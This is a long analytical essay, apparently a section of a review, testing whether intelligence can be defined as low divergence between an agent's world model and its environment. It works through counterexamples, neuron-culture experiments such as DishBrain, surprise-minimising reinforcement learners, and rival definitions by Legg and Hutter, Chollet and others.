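*A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* proposes Daisyworld as a candidate for a good regulator with a world model. The share of white daisies rises with the sun's brightness, so we could estimate the brightness by counting flowers. The daisies therefore model the sun in roughly Conant and Ashby's sense. But they predict nothing, and if the sun becomes too bright, they die out and the temperature jumps.

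An observer could also say that the planet prefers temperatures at which daisies grow, which would make its preference gap tiny. Few people would call the planet intelligent on that basis. Daisyworld is therefore a counterexample to any version of the definition that lets an observer choose the preferences, or that counts a reliable correlation as a model. It doesn't affect a version that requires the agent to make its own predictions.

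### A perfect forecaster that does nothing

An agent can also have an excellent model and never use it, which is the converse of Brooks's robots. Suppose the long-time resident of the rainy town, who knows it rains on 80% of days, hates getting wet but never takes an umbrella. Her model error is zero and her preference gap is 3.19 nats. The newcomer still thinks it rains on half of days, but takes an umbrella every morning and gets wet on only 5% of days. Judged by model error, the resident is more intelligent than the newcomer.

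Chen makes the same point with an example of two people who both predict rain, but only one of them brings an umbrella. He adds that if accurate prediction were enough for intelligence, systems that forecast weather and earthquakes would count as intelligent.

One good reply is that intelligence is an ability, and people can't always use their abilities. A completely paralysed mathematician may be brilliant. But if we gave her a way to communicate, she could choose between plans and explain her choice. If we connected a weather model to a floodgate, someone would still have to add a goal and a way to choose when to open it. The forecaster has no way to choose, and better forecasts wouldn't give it one.

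A cleverer reply is that predicting can amount to acting. If a forecaster could predict exactly which move a chess grandmaster would make in any position, we could win games by playing the moves it predicted. Chen reports a related argument by David Gamez, who treats an AI system's output as its prediction, so predicting accurately is the same as achieving the system's goal. Chen objects that this works only if the system has a single goal. The chess example also depends on the forecaster predicting a grandmaster's moves. A perfect forecaster of tides has an equally small model error, but its predictions don't help us decide what to do with a boat unless someone supplies a destination.

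Perfect prediction also does not guarantee knowing what would happen if somebody intervened, as the earlier example of fever and infection showed. *Predictive coding is not a theory of anticipation* makes a similar point about generative models in neuroscience. Such a model links neural activity to sensory input, whereas a model in physics relates measurable quantities, which lets us work out, for example, that compressing a gas will raise its pressure.

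The passive forecaster is the clearest counterexample to the model-error reading. It counts equally against the inference gap, because the resident may reason perfectly about the rain. Only the preference gap shows that something has gone wrong.

### Catching a ball

Once a high ball is coming down, a fielder can catch it by watching it and adjusting her running speed so that the angle at which she looks up at it stays the same. This is simpler than predicting where the ball will land, which depends on its speed, its spin and the wind.

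The method works because of a simple piece of geometry. If the ball is h metres above her eyes and d metres away along the ground, then

d = h / tan(angle)

If the angle stays at 45°, she is 20 metres away when the ball is 20 metres up and 10 metres away when it is 10 metres up. When the height reaches zero, so does the distance. She never has to know where the ball will land, and if a gust of wind moves it, she changes speed as soon as the angle starts to change.

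If we asked a fielder to mark where a ball would land at the start of its flight, she might be wrong by many metres. A spectator with a radar could predict the landing point much more accurately and still be unable to catch the ball. An agent can therefore be very skilled despite a large error about some part of its environment.

Defenders can answer that an agent with a good model would choose the same method. Belousov and colleagues, in *Catching Heuristics Are Optimal Control Policies* (2016), calculated how a catcher should run if she had a model of the ball's flight but saw the ball imperfectly. The best strategy looked like the familiar rules of thumb when she had enough time to keep watching the ball, but relied more on prediction when she had too little time to react. In the dark-room conversation, Clark also allows that simple heuristics might turn out to be ways of minimising free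 energy, but he sees no proof that they always are.

This is a strong reply to the claim that the fielder's method is irrational, but it doesn't show that she has the model, since the same running pattern could come from evolution, practice or a coach's advice. The example still shows that an agent can exploit a regularity without being able to predict much else, so the definition would have to say which parts of the environment a good model must get right.

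### Changing the world to fit the model

An agent can also reduce the divergence by simplifying its environment. Imagine three librarians whose catalogues give the wrong location for a tenth of their books. The first moves those books to where the catalogue lists them. The second corrects the catalogue instead. The third throws out the books and their catalogue cards. All three catalogues are now accurate, so each librarian's model error is zero, but the first has improved the library, the second has learnt about it and the third has damaged it.

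Sun and Firestone raise the same problem for an individual. If a thirsty person's desire to drink is a prediction that she is drinking, she can remove the error by finding water or by dropping the prediction. Dropping the prediction is often easier. People do forgo water when they are fasting or know that it is unsafe, which counts against the reply that this prediction can't be revised.

Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that predictions differ in precision, meaning how confidently the agent holds them. An agent acts on its most confident predictions and revises the others. A hunger striker, for example, temporarily gives more weight to social or ideological expectations than to signals from her body. This describes how an agent might choose between acting and learning, but the choice depends on the weight of each expectation, since the size of the mismatch is the same either way.

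Choosing whether to measure the agent's model against the environment before or after the agent changed it doesn't separate evasion from useful change. If we use the earlier environment, the librarian who threw out books gets no credit, but neither does the one who tidied the shelves, or a farmer who drains a marsh so that she can rely on her harvest. If we use the changed environment, all three get full credit. The preference gap can separate the cases if the librarian wants a complete collection, but one who wanted only a small, tidy library could throw out the books and still close the gap.

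| Case | Model error | Inference gap | Preference gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | Zero once the agent expects darkness | Zero with exact reasoning | Large if it wants food or company | Counterexample to the model-error and inference-gap readings |
| Thermostat | Depends on the heater, if the setting is a prediction | Applies only to attributed beliefs | Small if the setting is a preference | Regulation doesn't require predictions |
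| Braitenberg's vehicles | No predictions to score | Applies only to attributed beliefs | Depends on the attributed preference | Purposeful behaviour is weak evidence of a model |
| Brooks's Herbert | No map to score | No explicit beliefs | Can be small for collecting cans | Narrow competence doesn't require a map |
| Daisyworld | No predictions to score | Applies only to attributed beliefs | Tiny if an observer picks the preferences | Counterexample if correlation or attributed preference is enough |
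| Passive forecaster | Zero | Zero | Large if it has preferences | Clearest counterexample to the model-error reading |
| Fielder | Can be large for the landing point | No belief about the landing point needed | Small | Skill may require accuracy about very little |
| Librarians | Zero for all three | Unaffected | Depends on what each wants | Model error can't separate learning, improvement and evasion |

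## Experiments on neurons and artificial agents

Modelling and intelligence may be separable in principle, but the proposed definition could still be a useful approximation if better learners nearly always had more accurate models. To test this, researchers would have to measure an agent's model and its competence separately. The best-known experiments on the free-energy principle mostly measure only one of them.

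### Telling two sources apart in a dish

The definition is most likely to hold for a network of living neurons that can't affect what it senses, because such a network can lower its average free energy only by improving its model or its inferences. Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, 2023) grew neurons from rat embryos in dishes with electrodes on the floor and stimulated them through 32 of the electrodes. A computer switched two hidden sources on and off at random. Half of these electrodes copied source 1 with 75% probability and source 2 with 25% probability, and the other half did the reverse.

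If only source 1 was on, an average of 12 electrodes in the first half and 4 in the second half delivered a pulse. If only source 2 was on, the averages were reversed. A network could therefore learn to tell the sources apart without feedback on whether it was right, much as someone at a party learns to separate two voices. Training lasted 100 sessions, each delivering one pattern of pulses per second for 256 seconds.

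Across 30 experiments, neurons near some electrodes came to fire more strongly when source 1 was on, and those near other electrodes when source 2 was on. A drug that blocks one of the main ways neurons change their connections weakened the effect, which suggests that the cultures were learning.

Calculating free energy requires knowing the neurons' "beliefs", which nobody can measure directly. Isomura and colleagues therefore fitted a simple mathematical network to the recordings. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Earlier work had shown that the function this network minimises has the same form as variational free energy for this kind of task. We can therefore interpret the activity as a belief about which sources are on, the connection strengths as beliefs about how the sources drive the electrodes, and the thresholds as expectations about how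 often each source is on.

Isomura and colleagues used only data from the first 10 sessions to predict how the connections would change over the other 90. The electrodes can't measure individual connections, so the researchers compared their predictions with strengths estimated from the fitted network. The error stayed below 4%, but this is a squared error, so the predicted strengths could still differ from the estimated ones by up to a fifth of their overall size. They also report predicting more than 80% of the neurons' responses in the last session.

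Isomura and colleagues grant that the free-energy principle can arguably describe any biological data, so mapping neurons onto beliefs would not validate it. They therefore made predictions, which do test the fitted network as a model of these cells. But the predictions can't show that the cells are performing inference, because the network's cost function and its free energy are the same function. Describing the culture as reducing a cost function, without mentioning beliefs, would lead to the same predictions. The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* therefore goes too far in presenting the work as a demonstration that such networks perform variational Bayesian inference.

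### Did the cultures learn the right model?

Isomura and colleagues knew exactly how the sources drove the electrodes, so they could compare the cultures' estimated beliefs about that relationship with the truth. The error in these beliefs shrank over the sessions. It was larger in cultures treated with bicuculline, which makes neurons fire more readily, or diazepam, which makes them fire less readily. These cultures also separated the sources less well.

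This fits the proposed definition because the cultures with less accurate models did worse. But both measures come from the same firing, so a drug that disrupts the firing could easily affect both. Isomura and colleagues had predicted the failure by simulating an ideal observer that expected each source to be on 80% or 20% of the time instead of the true 50%. Their prediction was correct, but many other theories would also predict that neurons learn badly when a drug disturbs their normal level of activity.

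In four further experiments, every electrode copied either source with equal probability. When only one source was on, an average of 16 electrodes delivered a pulse, whichever source it was, so no learner could tell the two cases apart. The estimated connections still moved down the free-energy gradient. Such a network could predict its input perfectly and still be wrong about what caused it.

In *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025) repeated the original task at the University of Tokyo, with 27 experiments on 12 cultures and a much denser array of electrodes. Free energy fell again. Complexity rose because the cultures' estimated beliefs moved further in response to the stimuli, but accuracy rose more.

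This is a useful replication by a different group, but it isn't an independent check on how to translate firing into beliefs, because Mayama and colleagues calculated free energy with the same kind of fitted network. One of their results suggests that the cultures were far from ideal observers. When only one source is on, the belief about that source should move more than the belief about the other. This happened in 63% of sessions for source 1 and 55% for source 2, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

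Mayama and colleagues also tracked integrated information, roughly the information that the parts of a network carry jointly but not separately. Some theorists had expected it to rise as free energy fell. Integrated information rose at first but then declined or levelled off, and on average it was slightly higher in sessions with higher free energy (a correlation of 0.36). It correlated much more strongly with how far the beliefs moved (0.89). Free energy therefore only partly describes how a network changes as it learns, even when the network can't act.

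### Playing Pong

Cultures that can act are a harder case, because they can also lower their free energy by changing what they sense. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connects cultures of mouse or human neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Kagan works at Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company, and Friston was a co-author.

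Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the neurons. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's height, and the pulse rate indicated how far away it was. Activity in other parts of the dish moved the paddle up or down. When the paddle hit the ball, the culture received a brief, regular burst of pulses. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random places and times, and the ball then set off again in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, as active inference implies, the cultures should learn to hit the ball without any other reward.

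They recorded 239 twenty-minute sessions with 20 cultures, and 160 control sessions in which the paddle was controlled by a dish without cells, a culture that received no information about the ball, or random noise from a computer. Only the cultures that could sense the ball had significantly longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than in the first five, and by then they outperformed every control group.

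The human cultures started significantly worse than the empty dishes and the random noise, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. Kagan and colleagues also found no robust learning from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what happened after a miss:

| Version | After a miss | Rally length |
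|---|---|---|
| Random pulses | Four seconds of random pulses, then the ball restarts in a random direction | Rose during the session |
| Silence | No pulses for the same period, then the ball restarts in a random direction | No significant rise, but longer than with no feedback by the end |
| No feedback | The ball bounces back and play continues | No significant rise |

Silence is about as predictable as input can be, so an agent that only wanted predictable input might miss on purpose in the second version, as in the dark room. Kagan and colleagues answer that missing is still less predictable than keeping the ball in play, because the ball restarts in an unpredictable direction. Their explanation fits the order of the results, in which the most unpredictable consequence of missing produced the most learning.

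However, the pulses after a hit and after a miss differ in duration and voltage as well as predictability. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from the same system, reports that the regular burst lasts a tenth of a second at 75 millivolts, while the random pulses last four seconds at 150 millivolts. Long, strong stimulation might disrupt whatever connections led to the miss, even if it were regular. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the random pulses may destabilise connections and the regular ones stabilise them. One could test whether unpredictability matters by delivering the pulses after each miss in a fixed pattern, without changing their number, voltage or total duration. If it does, the cultures should learn less.

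Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the neurons' responses as a stand-in for average surprisal, rather than calculating free energy from a generative model. This entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after the random pulses, as they had predicted. But once they adjusted for the number of times the neurons fired, it was even higher after silence, which had produced less learning than the pulses. Response entropy is also a doubtful measure of surprise, because a culture that stopped firing would have zero response entropy. Kagan and colleagues call these results supportive but not conclusive. As a test of the proposed definition, the experiment measures competence at one game, but not the model error, the inference gap or the preference gap.

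### The argument over "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues claim in their paper's title that the neurons "exhibit sentience", which they define as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. In a letter signed by thirty researchers, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) observed that the paper had brought positive media coverage but also a widespread negative reaction from scientists.

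Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had meant "sentience" in a deflationary sense. The free-energy literature uses "surprise" in the same way to refer to a quantity, and "belief" to refer to a probability distribution. They recommended that papers include glossaries. They also noted that researchers have identified at least 71 definitions of intelligence and that their own usage fits many of them.

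A clear definition helps readers of the whole paper, but most people will know only the title, and to them "sentience" suggests feelings. In Carnap's terms, the technical meaning may be exact, but it isn't very similar to the everyday one. The appeal to 71 definitions is also weak, because a list that long probably includes one that suits almost any system. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, admired the work but described the neurons' behaviour as simple circuit responses.

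### Neurons against reinforcement learners

Khajehnejad and colleagues compared DishBrain with three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards. A culture plays about 69 rallies in a twenty-minute session, so the researchers trained each algorithm for 70. With this little practice, the cultures outperformed the algorithms on several measures of play. Kagan and others at Cortical Labs took part in the study, so an independent group should repeat it.

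The result concerns how much a learner learns from a small amount of experience. Khajehnejad and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement-learning algorithms usually need a lot of experience, and they deliberately limited the algorithms' training to what a culture could experience in the same time. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the cultures would still outperform algorithms that trained for longer.

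The comparison also can't show that the cultures won because they had better models. None of the three algorithms (Deep Q Network, Advantage Actor-Critic and Proximal Policy Optimization) learns an explicit model of the game, and the comparison measures how well each learner played, not how accurately it could predict the ball. The cultures' advantage could come from any other difference between about a million living cells and a computer program.

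### Rewarding an agent for avoiding surprise

A programmer can make low surprisal a software agent's only goal. Berseth and colleagues did this with a reinforcement learner called SMIRL. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, explain that SMIRL estimates each state's probability from the states it has visited so far in the current episode. Its reward for reaching a state is the logarithm of that probability, which is the negative of the surprisal.

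Suppose a walking robot's estimate gives standing a probability of 90% and lying down 10%. Standing then earns a reward of −0.105 and lying down −2.303, so the robot tries to stay on its feet. This takes skill on the deck of a ship in a storm, but on a firm floor, a robot that started the episode lying down could do equally well by never getting up. Berseth and colleagues therefore intended SMIRL for "unstable" environments, which change whatever the agent does. Furutanpey and Dustdar point out that SMIRL faces the dark-room problem in stable environments.

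They illustrate this with two small grids. In one, an agent has to catch butterflies that move at random. Minimising surprise suits this task, whereas an agent that seeks out prediction errors would be distracted by the random movement. In the other, the agent has to find the exit of a maze where nothing else moves. An agent that minimises surprise can stay still in this maze, so one that seeks information does better.

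Furutanpey and Dustdar propose a single reward for both grids. It favours information about how the environment works and penalises randomness that no amount of learning could remove:

reward = information gain − λ × irreducible uncertainty

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The information gain is the agent's expected surprisal minus the part that would remain if it knew how the environment worked. If the agent knows that a coin is fair, its expected surprisal is 0.693 nats, but all of this is irreducible, so it gains no information by tossing the coin. If it knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, and thinks both equally likely, its expected surprisal is again 0.693 nats. None of this is irreducible, because one toss will settle the matter, so the information gain is 0.693.

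This reward gives an agent a reason to explore the maze, but the reason disappears as the agent learns. Once it has a perfect model of the maze, it has no more information to gain. Nothing in the maze is random either, so the penalty is zero for every action. In principle, the agent then has no reason to prefer the exit to any other square, so it needs a goal as well as a model.

Furutanpey and Dustdar present their work mainly as theory and leave detailed comparisons with other agents to a later study. The T-shaped maze described earlier is stronger evidence that seeking information can help, although the agents there also sought the reward.

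### A result that would favour the definition

None of these experiments compares the accuracy of different agents' models with their general competence, which is the comparison needed to test the definition. Researchers could make this comparison by giving many kinds of agent the same wide range of unfamiliar tasks, scoring each agent's performance, and separately measuring its model error. The definition would gain strong support if agents with smaller errors were reliably more competent, and if model error predicted competence better than other measures, such as how far ahead an agent plans, how much practice it has had and how quickly it learns.

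The researchers would have to use simulated environments, because they would need to know the true probabilities. They should also score every agent's predictions on the same observations, so that no agent could get a low error by staying in a dark room. Some agents could output their predictions directly. For others, the researchers could recover a model from the agent's choices, as Richens and colleagues did.

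The researchers would also have to decide which parts of the environment count. Zhu notes that a model needs to reproduce only the properties that matter for its purpose. A model of the atmosphere, for example, can leave out whatever doesn't help forecast the weather. This is sensible advice for building a model, but in this test the researchers would need to fix the list of properties before seeing what the successful agents knew. Otherwise, their choice alone could produce a correlation between accuracy and competence.

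In the DishBrain recordings, Kagan and colleagues found that rallies were longer in cultures whose neurons fired more, and shorter in cultures with uneven activity between the regions that moved the paddle. These correlations were exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons. Still, anyone who found that cultures with lower model error played better would have to check whether the error predicted anything about performance that the firing rate did not. There should be enough variation between cultures to study this, since *Graph-based representation learning of neuronal dynamics and behavior* used recordings of 24 DishBrain cultures to look for what separates successful from unsuccessful learning.

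A correlation could also arise because good models and good planning tend to occur together. To separate them, researchers could build four versions of the same agent, combining an accurate or inaccurate model with a planner that looks one or twenty steps ahead. If intelligence is only low model error, the two versions with the accurate model are equally intelligent, and the one that looks one step ahead is more intelligent than a twenty-step planner with a slightly worse model. If that twenty-step planner did better on most of the tasks, it would be evidence against the definition.

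## Testing the proposal as a definition of intelligence

Some of the counterexamples above depend on details that a defender of the definition could change. An agent gets a perfect score in a dark room only if it can choose what to observe, and the newcomer to a rainy town scores badly only because we measured their model before they had learnt anything. To compare the definition fairly with its rivals, we need the version hardest to refute.

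### The strongest version

Suppose a tester places every agent in the same large set of environments. The agent observes each one for a fixed period, and the tester then scores its predictions of new observations that it can't influence. If D(e) is the agent's model error in environment e at that point, and w(e) is the weight of that environment, the agent's overall error is

E = Σ w(e) D(e)

Under the strongest version of the definition, if two agents have the same memory and computing time, the one with the lower overall error is more intelligent.

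These conditions rule out the dark room, because the tester chooses the observations, and the photographic memory, because the tester uses new data. Someone who has studied only a clock will do badly in most of the other environments. Poth and colleagues similarly hold that accurate prediction includes transferring predictions from one context to another.

The condition on resources is more debatable. Legg and Hutter (2007) argue in *Universal Intelligence* that efficiency is not part of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they say, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Comparing only agents with equal resources avoids this problem but leaves the many pairs with unequal resources unranked. A tester could instead report each agent's error and resources separately.

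### Comparing agents without knowing the truth

Although nobody can calculate a model error directly outside a simulation, a tester can still compare two agents. Average surprisal is entropy plus model error, and if both agents predict the same observations from the same information, the entropy is the same for both. It therefore cancels when we subtract one average from the other:

surprisal of A − surprisal of B = model error of A − model error of B

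In the rainy town, the newcomer averages 0.693 nats and the long-time resident 0.500. The difference of 0.193 nats is also the difference between their model errors. We can estimate this difference from the two forecasts and a record of wet and dry days, without knowing that the true chance of rain is 80%.

The list must cover enough days to show which forecaster is better. The newcomer's surprisal is 0.470 nats higher than the resident's on a wet day but 0.916 nats lower on a dry one. Over ten days, the newcomer would therefore look like the better forecaster if at least four were dry, which happens about 12% of the time if the days are independent. Over 100 days, the standard error of the average difference in surprisal is only 0.055 nats.

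Researchers already compare text-prediction programs in this way. A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, by giving short codes to likely continuations, and the number of bits it needs per character is in effect its average surprisal. Legg and Hutter describe Matt Mahoney's proposal to replace the Turing test with a text-compression test. In 2007, before modern language models, they put the best programs at about 1.5 bits per character of English and humans at about 1. If those figures were right, the programs' model error was about half a bit per character larger than people's, although nobody knew the true entropy of English.

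Legg and Hutter doubt that a powerful compressor would easily become a general artificial intelligence. They note that a young child knows a lot about interacting with the world, but that this knowledge would be of little use for compressing an encyclopedia. Subtraction also gives only differences between errors, so a tester could rank agents but could not say that one has half the error of another or that any has reached zero.

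### What the tester still has to decide

To test the definition, we have to find out what each agent predicts. Most animals can't state their predictions, and people often can't either, so we might have to infer them from choices. But someone who never takes an umbrella may think it never rains, or may not mind getting wet. To tell which, we would have to know what she wants and assume that she acts on it, so the measured error would partly reflect her preferences and planning. Rewards can give an animal a reason to reveal what it expects, but Legg and Hutter point out that it is then hard to separate solving a task from learning what the task is.

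The tester also has to choose which variables to include, because surprisal gives every nat the same weight, whatever it is about. Suppose a lion is nearby on 1% of the occasions when an antelope looks up. If the antelope knows only this rate, learning to predict lions perfectly would reduce its average surprisal by just 0.056 nats. Learning that a certain leaf is moving 80% of the time, and not 50%, would reduce it by 0.193 nats. By this measure, the leaf is more than three times as important as the lion. The tester could give lions more weight, but the reason would be that lions matter more to antelopes, so the test would then depend on the antelope's preferences.

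Finally, agents that act may no longer face the same observations, in which case the entropy doesn't cancel. For example, the gardener who looked under the awning had a lower average surprisal than if she had watched the lawn, but a larger model error. Hafner and colleagues similarly point out that a designer can ignore the entropy of an agent's inputs if the agent learns from a fixed dataset, but generally not if its actions affect those inputs.

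The strongest version avoids this by having every agent predict the same observations. But then no agent gets credit for knowing where to look or which experiment to run. A chemist who can design a decisive experiment may be no better than her colleagues at predicting the results of experiments designed by others.

### Success across many environments

Legg and Hutter's own definition is based on success. They reviewed many existing definitions and concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for this is

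Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe has about a thousandth the weight of one that takes 10.

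The formula ranks simple agents plausibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A program that records which actions have led to rewards, and usually repeats the best of them, scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

Another of their examples shows the difference between planning and knowledge. At the bottom of a playground slide, an agent can rest and get a small reward, or climb and get none. After climbing, it always slides down and gets a larger reward. Over two turns, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, except when it acts at random. An agent that keeps the same kind of records but looks two rewards ahead will climb. The two agents can predict equally accurately and so have the same overall error E, but Legg and Hutter's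 measure gives a higher rank to the one that looks ahead.

Prediction doesn't appear in their formula and matters only when it helps an agent earn rewards. They describe an environment so complex that an agent is unlikely to predict what it will see next, but where every action earns the maximum reward, so a bad model doesn't reduce what the agent earns. They also don't mind if an agent succeeds by looking up its answers in a gigantic table.

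Still, some of the environments in the sum reward correct predictions, so forecasting is part of what the formula measures. Legg and Hutter say the formula can be viewed as extending José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test from passive environments to active ones. The C-Test consists of puzzles graded by complexity, such as finding the next letter after a, d, g, j. The strongest version of the proposed definition is also a passive test. Legg and Hutter remark of another passive test that "succeeding in the real world requires you to be more than an insightful spectator".

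Their measure is no easier to apply than the proposed definition. Nobody can compute K in general, so a tester could only approximate Υ, using a sample of environments and a substitute for K. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure the programs, so changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but admit the problem has no elegant solution yet.

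### Learning, prediction and useful structure

*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) summarises François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which an agent acquires skills, given its prior knowledge and limited experience. Suppose two people who start with the same knowledge reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000. On this definition, the quicker learner is more intelligent, although both now play equally well. Prediction is only one of the skills an agent might acquire.

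The strongest version above ignores learning speed because it scores agents only after they have learnt. A tester could include speed by adding up each agent's excess surprisal as it learns. Suppose one newcomer predicts a 50% chance of rain for ten days before learning the true odds, and another does so for 100 days. Both end with a model error of zero, but their total excess surprisal is 1.9 and 19 nats respectively.

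The definition in Özkural (2017), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part III*, is much closer to the proposal. It makes intelligence the capability to solve prediction problems. Özkural keeps Legg and Hutter's preference for simple environments but replaces expected reward with a measure of how well an agent's models fit the data. Each model contributes

2^(−length of the model in bits) × the probability it gave to the data

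so a longer model has to predict better to count as much. Suppose it takes 5 bits to write down the newcomer's 50% forecast and 12 bits to write down the resident's 80%. We can compare them by adding each model's length to its total surprisal in bits. After ten days, eight of them wet, the totals are 15 bits for the newcomer's model and 19.2 for the resident's, so the simpler model counts for more. After 100 days, 80 of them wet, the totals are 105 and 84.2, and the more accurate model counts for more.

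Özkural claims that minimising free energy is equivalent to this kind of learning, with an agent's internal states as the questions and its sensations as the answers. But he drops the entropy of the sensations from his argument because it is "constant", which is true only for an agent that observes without acting.

Chen compares six kinds of definition, based on IQ tests, complex problem-solving, rewards, adaptation, learning efficiency and prediction. He finds that those based on prediction have high explanatory power and are practical to test. But his own definition also includes the ability to benefit from predictions, so it needs a rule for combining that with the ability to predict. The resident predicts the rain better but the newcomer benefits more, so which is more intelligent depends on how much each ability counts.

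Djordjevic's own proposal draws on thermodynamics. Crystals and hurricanes are ordered but not intelligent, so he argues that only useful internal structure should count. He gives each system three scores:

- how often it achieves its goals across a range of environments
- how many bits its internal state carries about future variables that matter to those goals
- how many of these useful bits it gains per unit of energy dissipated while learning

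Prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence in his view, because a system could perfectly track fluctuations that don't matter.

Djordjevic illustrates this with three agents that see two random bits, only one of which determines the right action. The first agent stores only the relevant bit, the second stores both, and the third stores only the irrelevant bit. The first two choose perfectly in training. But when he varied the amount of irrelevant information, the first scored 1.00 for success across environments and the second scored 0.54. The second also used 50% more energy, although this figure is based on assumed energy values, not physical measurements.

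This handles the antelope's problem, because the leaf would earn no credit. But an agent can have useful information and still be inaccurate. An agent that stored the opposite of the relevant bit and acted on it would have one useful bit but choose wrongly every time, and only its success score would show the mistake.

### Writing rewards as a divergence

A defender could reply that success and divergence are not really rivals, because we can write almost any goal as a divergence. Hafner and colleagues do this by turning rewards into a target distribution. If outcome x has reward r(x), its target probability is

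τ(x) = e^(r(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose staying dry is worth 1 and getting wet is worth 0. Then Z is e + 1, or 3.718, and the target probability of staying dry is 0.731. If a plan keeps the agent dry with probability p, the divergence from the plan's outcomes to the target is

D = p ln(p / 0.731) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.269)

The logarithm of each target probability is the reward minus ln Z, so we can rewrite this as

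D = ln Z − expected reward − entropy of the outcomes

Since ln Z is the same for every plan, an agent lowers D by increasing the sum of the expected reward and the entropy. Here are three plans for a day in the rainy town:

| Plan | Chance of staying dry | Expected reward | Entropy | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | 20% | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.613 |
| Leaky umbrella | 75% | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.001 |
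| Good umbrella | 95% | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.165 |

The good umbrella has a higher expected reward, but the leaky umbrella has the lowest divergence because its outcomes are more varied. Multiplying the rewards by ten makes the effect of this variation relatively small. The good umbrella then has a lower divergence than the leaky one, at 0.30 compared with 1.94.

Hafner and colleagues also recover ordinary expected reward exactly, using a target that multiplies e^(r(x)) by the probability of x under the agent's actual plan. If we leave this target unnormalised, the entropy cancels and D is minus the expected reward. D still has the form of a KL divergence, but it is −0.95 for the good umbrella, and a KL divergence between two probability distributions can't be negative. The target also changes whenever the plan does.

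The rewriting is nonetheless useful for designing agents. It covers perception and action with one objective and explains several methods of exploration. For example, if the agent is uncertain how the world works, the divergence can include a term for information gain. Hafner and colleagues conclude that an agent that learns a representation from past data should also seek future data that is informative about that representation. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

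*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) and Millidge and colleagues give a further reason for combining beliefs and outcomes in one divergence. The combined divergence is at least as large as the divergence for outcomes alone, so an agent that keeps the combined divergence small also keeps its outcomes close to the ones it prefers.

But the rewriting makes divergence less informative about intelligence, because the agent's goal is now contained in the target. A chess player who tries to win and one who tries to lose both minimise a divergence of this form, with opposite rewards. Two agents with very different abilities can also both reach zero divergence. Suppose one agent's target gives equal probability to 100 situations, one of which is being in a dark room. It reaches zero by spending equal time in each, whereas staying in the dark room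 would leave a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. An agent whose target contains only the dark room reaches zero by never leaving it.

Hafner and colleagues suggest that what distinguishes intelligent agents may be their use of especially expressive models as targets, but they leave this as a hypothesis for future work. If they are right, the breadth of what an agent can model and seek out matters more than how small its divergence is.

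### Scoring three agents

A forecaster, a thermostat and a mountain guide can illustrate how the measures differ. The forecaster is a machine that learns the true odds in any environment it observes, but it has no goals and never acts. The thermostat keeps a well-insulated room within a degree of 20°C. The guide works in changeable weather and could learn to do many other jobs well.

An observer might interpret the thermostat's setting as both a prediction and a preference that the room will be within a degree of 20°C 95% of the time. This steady room is always within that range, so the model error is −ln 0.95, or 0.051 nats. The prediction and the preference are identical, so the preference gap is zero.

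The guide relies on ten independent signs of the weather. Each appears on 80% of mornings, but she thinks the figure is 70%, so her model error is 0.257 nats. When she hears thunder, she puts the chance of a storm at 80%, but Bayes' rule under her own model would give 90%. She wants a 99% chance of getting her group safely to a hut, and her best plan gives her 90%.

| Agent | Model error | Inference gap | Preference gap | Legg and Hutter's measure |
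|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 0 | 0 | Undefined, as it has no preferences | Very low, as it earns only what comes without acting |
| Thermostat | 0.051 | 0, for a suitable attributed belief | 0 | Very low, as it can do only one thing |
| Guide | 0.257 | 0.044 | 0.144 | Highest |

The guide does worst on all three divergences and best on Legg and Hutter's measure. The figures are invented, but the pattern is a general one, because a changeable world is harder to learn, people in a hurry can rarely reason exactly, and they fall short of difficult goals more often. The guide could close her preference gap by staying in the hut and wanting only that.

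The strongest version of the definition ranks the agents more sensibly, because it measures their error across many environments. The thermostat's one fixed prediction would be badly wrong in most of them, so the thermostat would rank below the guide. But the forecaster would still come first, with an overall error of zero. If we treated its forecasts as actions, Legg and Hutter's measure would give it credit only in environments that reward correct predictions.

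### Intelligence as epistemic skill

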